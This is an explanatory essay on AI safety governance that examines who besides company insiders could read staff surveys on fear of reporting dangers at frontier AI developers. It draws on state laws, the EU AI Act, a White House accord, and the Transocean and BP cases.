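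California has a stricter rule, but it covers only individual reports. The state passed SB 53 in 2025, and FindLaw reproduces its employee protections. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly.

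The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains nearly the same provisions. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Its protections for employees begin on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

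The rule has one safeguard that surveys lack. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share that report with the accused. Surveys have no equivalent because their results usually concern a group. If 40 percent of staff are afraid of "the executives", the executives are still the people most likely to receive that figure.

The rule also has gaps, because a quarterly briefing can come too late if the danger is close. Suppose Transocean had been required to brief its directors every 91 days, and the findings on fear had been ready the day the interviews ended, 35 days before the blowout. The chance of a briefing within those 35 days would have been 35 in 91, or 38 percent.

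The anonymous channel is also open only to "covered employees", whom Illinois defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no such responsibility may not qualify, even if he sees something alarming. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under Californian law. A survey could include both that engineer and a colleague in London.

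In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. The Illinois Act lists no fine for failing to provide the channel and gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, so an employee there would have to rely on other laws.

Directors may also receive bad news under the White House accord, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The text is one page long, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

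The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will set up controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The controls cover what models do, such as hacking into systems or helping someone make a chemical weapon. None of the commitments requires the outside auditor to look at the staff, but the auditor could reasonably argue that the controls don't work if the people who notice failures are afraid to report them, and include a staff survey in the report to the committee.

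### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring outside audits. From 1 January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which deals with the company's safety framework and what it publishes about its models. The anonymous channel is in Section 20, so the auditor has no duty to check whether it works or anybody trusts it.

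He could still ask for a survey. The Act requires him to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have enough authority, and the company must give him all the material he reasonably needs. The company could reply that he does not need a survey of morale for that assessment, and the Act does not settle who would be right.

If a survey result did get into the auditor's report, the company would have trouble keeping it secret. It must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days. It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. A finding that researchers are afraid of their executives would be embarrassing, but it probably wouldn't fit any of these exceptions.

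To keep the auditor independent, the Act bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the outcome. But the company chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Lloyd's Register had a similar relationship with Transocean, and it reported the fear but gave the rig a favourable verdict.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An evaluator who works alongside staff for months could learn about their fear of reporting without a survey, by talking with them at lunch or noticing who stops talking when a manager comes in. But staff may think these conversations are risky, because Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR.

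California's law would probably not have protected a conversation of that kind. It covers disclosures to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and colleagues with the power to investigate the problem, but not to outside evaluators. The pledges would do more to reveal fear of reporting if they gave evaluators the right to see survey results and gave staff written permission to talk to evaluators.

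### Regulators and the public

Of the regulators, the European Commission has the best claim to see a survey's results. Its AI Office supervises the most capable models, and companies that sign the code must keep track of their processes, measures and key decisions so they can show the Office, on request, that they follow the safety chapter. If a company cited a survey as proof of its healthy risk culture, the Office could reasonably ask for the results.

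The AI Act also gives the Commission a power that applies whether or not a developer signed the code. *Article 91*, on the European Commission's website, lets it request "any additional information" it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act, and the developer risks a fine if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Meta could object that it never promised a healthy risk culture, so the Commission doesn't need a staff survey to assess its compliance. That objection would be weaker from OpenAI because it signed the code.

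The Commission would have to think of asking for a developer's survey. The House committee asked about Transocean's in July 2010 only after reading about it in a newspaper. The Commission could avoid having to think of it by asking every developer each year for a list of its staff surveys. Its power to examine things for itself would not help much, because *Article 92*, also on the European Commission's website, concerns access to the model and its source code.

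American regulators depend mainly on individual employees coming forward. In California an employee can go to the Attorney General, and in Illinois also to the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois agency receives redacted audit reports and, usually every three months, a summary of the risks from models a company uses internally, but it has no explicit right to see staff surveys.

The Illinois Act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts several kinds of document from the state's public records law, including "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but Section 30 does not cover employee reports, which are in Section 20. A court would probably understand what the legislature meant, but an employee deciding whether to write to the state might not want to rely on that.

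New York's RAISE Act does not add another reader of the results. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and other summaries. The text published by the New York State Senate lists no section on employees. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, and that the final version has neither.

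The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York will therefore hear about an accident sooner, but its Act has no rule to help it hear from worried staff beforehand. The Act lets a state body make further rules, which might be a way to add one.

None of these texts gives the public a right to survey results. European signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as needed to deal with systemic risks. Anthropic now has public shareholders, but American guidance on what to tell investors would probably not cover an occasional staff survey, just as it did not cover Transocean's. The simplest way to get figures published may be for the Future of Life Institute to add a question to the whistleblowing questionnaire it already sends to developers. It could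 ask whether they have surveyed their staff about fear of reporting, how many responded and what they said. A company could refuse to answer, as several have refused the whole questionnaire, but readers would see the refusal.

### The case for outside readers

People who want outsiders to read such surveys argue that the insiders who receive the results may be causing the fear. Outsiders also have no career at stake in the company, and they can compare it with its competitors.

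The first point fits Transocean well, because the reviewers traced the crew's fear to decisions made in Houston, and managers in Houston received the report. At OpenAI, the people who would read a survey about the dismissals would include those who ordered them. But insiders differ. At BP's Texas City refinery, the plant manager commissioned a survey and used its harsh results to ask for money, but the vice-presidents above him failed to act. An independent board committee might have been a better reader than the plant manager or the vice-presidents, because it would have had power over the vice-presidents and less reason to defend them.

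An outside reader may do nothing. Britain's Health and Safety Executive took no visible action in the seven months before its report on Transocean's North Sea rigs leaked. Also, if a manager punishes people, outsiders can only press the company to stop it.

That pressure may have some effect. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite research to support their claim that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. They hope that California's law will reduce the need for employees to report outside the company. A better policy doesn't necessarily reduce fear. OpenAI had an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation when it dismissed its three researchers. Still, a company that expects a regulator to ask about its staff has a reason to find out the answers first.

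Comparing companies is harder than it sounds. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are afraid, and 80 percent of the others fill in the survey at both. In each company, 70 percent of the frightened people who respond admit their fear. The only difference is that 40 percent of the frightened staff respond at the first company and 70 percent at the second, because they trust the survey more. The results are:

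$$\frac{300 \times 0.4 \times 0.7}{120 + 560} \approx 12\% \qquad \frac{300 \times 0.7 \times 0.7}{210 + 560} \approx 19\%$$

The second company looks 50 percent worse than the first, although its staff are no more afraid. An outsider who ranked the two would penalize the company with the more trustworthy survey. The response rates, 68 percent and 77 percent, would be the only sign that something was wrong. Comparisons are more useful when the gap is large or when they are between teams at the same company, where staff have at least received the same promises.

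### Why a company might not ask

Requiring a company to disclose its surveys could lead it to run fewer surveys or ask easier questions. For instance, it could ask only whether staff know how to raise a concern. Outsiders who see only the results may praise the company that asked the easier questions.

Lawsuits give companies another reason not to find out whether employees are afraid to report. Under the Californian law, an employee who claims retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order, for example to get his job back while the case goes on. The judge must consider the "chilling effect" on other employees, and a survey that showed fear rising after a dismissal would give the employee's lawyers evidence of that effect. Once he shows that his report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

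The Illinois Act could have a similar effect. It forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A chief executive who announces that everyone at his company feels free to report dangers may be able to argue that he believed it if he has never asked them, but not if last month's survey showed that a third of them were afraid to. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to run the survey, or to have a law firm commission it so that the results are more likely to stay confidential.

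The fines are too small to change this calculation much. The maximum in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company the Act defines as large. Managers would probably care more about damage to the company's reputation or to its case in a lawsuit.

A regulator can learn something from the companies that submit no survey, provided that others do. Suppose half of all developers have widespread fear. Of the calm companies, 80 percent send the regulator a survey to prove it, and of the fearful ones only 20 percent do. The chance that a company without a survey is one of the fearful ones is:

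$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

The voluntary European code could work in this way, but only if the AI Office asks questions when a company doesn't send a survey. The inference also fails if companies whose staff are afraid to report problems can get good results by choosing their own wording, because then they would all send their surveys. Requiring companies to ask specific questions would solve both problems.

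### Whether staff would still answer freely

Staff might be less candid if they knew outsiders would read the results. Many employees of AI developers own shares in their company. An employee who expects a bad result to reach the newspapers has a financial reason to answer favorably, even if nobody could identify him. He may also believe in the company and not want to help its competitors. Other employees may exaggerate problems because they want a regulator to step in, and more than a thousand have signed a petition asking the U.S. government to pace AI development.

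On the other hand, people who think nobody will act on their answers have little reason to risk answering honestly. An outside reader may make the survey worth filling in for them.

The Baker panel's survey of BP's refineries is some evidence that publication doesn't silence people. The workers knew from the instructions that the panel would publish the results, yet most of them responded and many were blunt about blame. But they had their union's support, 15 people had just died, and they didn't have the kind of stake in their employer that many AI researchers have. Nobody ran the same survey at BP with a promise to keep the results secret, so we can't tell how many more workers would have spoken up.

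The most sensible compromise is probably to give the regulator the full results and the public much less, such as the response rate and the answers to a few standard questions. Staff who worry about the share price could then answer honestly about their own team with less fear. The regulator would need to be able to keep the results confidential. In Europe, the information companies send to the AI Office under the code is supposed to stay confidential. Illinois lists an auditor's working papers, but not staff surveys, as exempt from public records requests, so a survey would be safer in the auditor's files than in a separate letter to the agency.

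### How an outside survey could work

A regulator could run the survey itself, as Norway's offshore regulator does, or require companies to hire an independent firm. Employees might trust a regulator more, but it would need enough staff to run the survey. The Future of Life Institute has backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and it also wants whistleblowers to be able to communicate with the Office anonymously. An independent firm would need rules like those for auditors in Illinois, with no financial interest in the company and a fee that does not depend on the results. It would be better for the regulator to choose the firm and bill the company, because a firm that hopes the company will hire it again has a reason to report favorable results.

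Outsiders can also look at results from small teams. If only 11 people on a safety team return the form, the company should not see their answers, but a regulator who has never met them could. The regulator could then ask the company about the team's work without mentioning the survey. Ideally, it would ask about several other teams too, so that nobody could tell which one had complained.

The main questions should be the same for every company and every year. A regulator could adapt the Baker panel's published statements about challenging supervisors and senior managers without fear, and add statements about admitting a security mistake and talking to an outside evaluator. But managers who know the questions in advance can hold a meeting to encourage reporting the week before the survey, which could improve the answers. Fixed questions can also become outdated. A questionnaire from 2023,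 for example, would not have mentioned embedded evaluators. The regulator could keep the main questions, change a few others each year, and choose the survey week without telling the company.

Companies should publish the response rate with every result. In the earlier example of a developer that dismissed its critics, the share of respondents who reported fear fell from 12 to 8 percent while the true share of staff who were afraid rose from 30 to 45 percent. An outsider who saw only the survey's 12 and 8 percent would conclude that things had improved. With the response rates, and assuming the respondents were honest, the outsider could work out that between 8 and 40 percent of all staff were afraid before the dismissals and between 5 and 52 percent after them. Those ranges don't prove that fear rose, but they are too wide to support a claim that it fell.

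Finally, the company should have a deadline for replying to its own staff. Existing laws already set similar deadlines. California requires monthly updates on individual reports, and Illinois gives companies 30 days to publish an audit. A company could be required to tell all its employees the survey results within 30 days of receiving them, along with what it will change, what it won't, and why. Since the company could still reply with empty phrases, the next survey should ask whether anything changed after the last one. That question would also help to separate employees who are afraid to report from those who think it is pointless.
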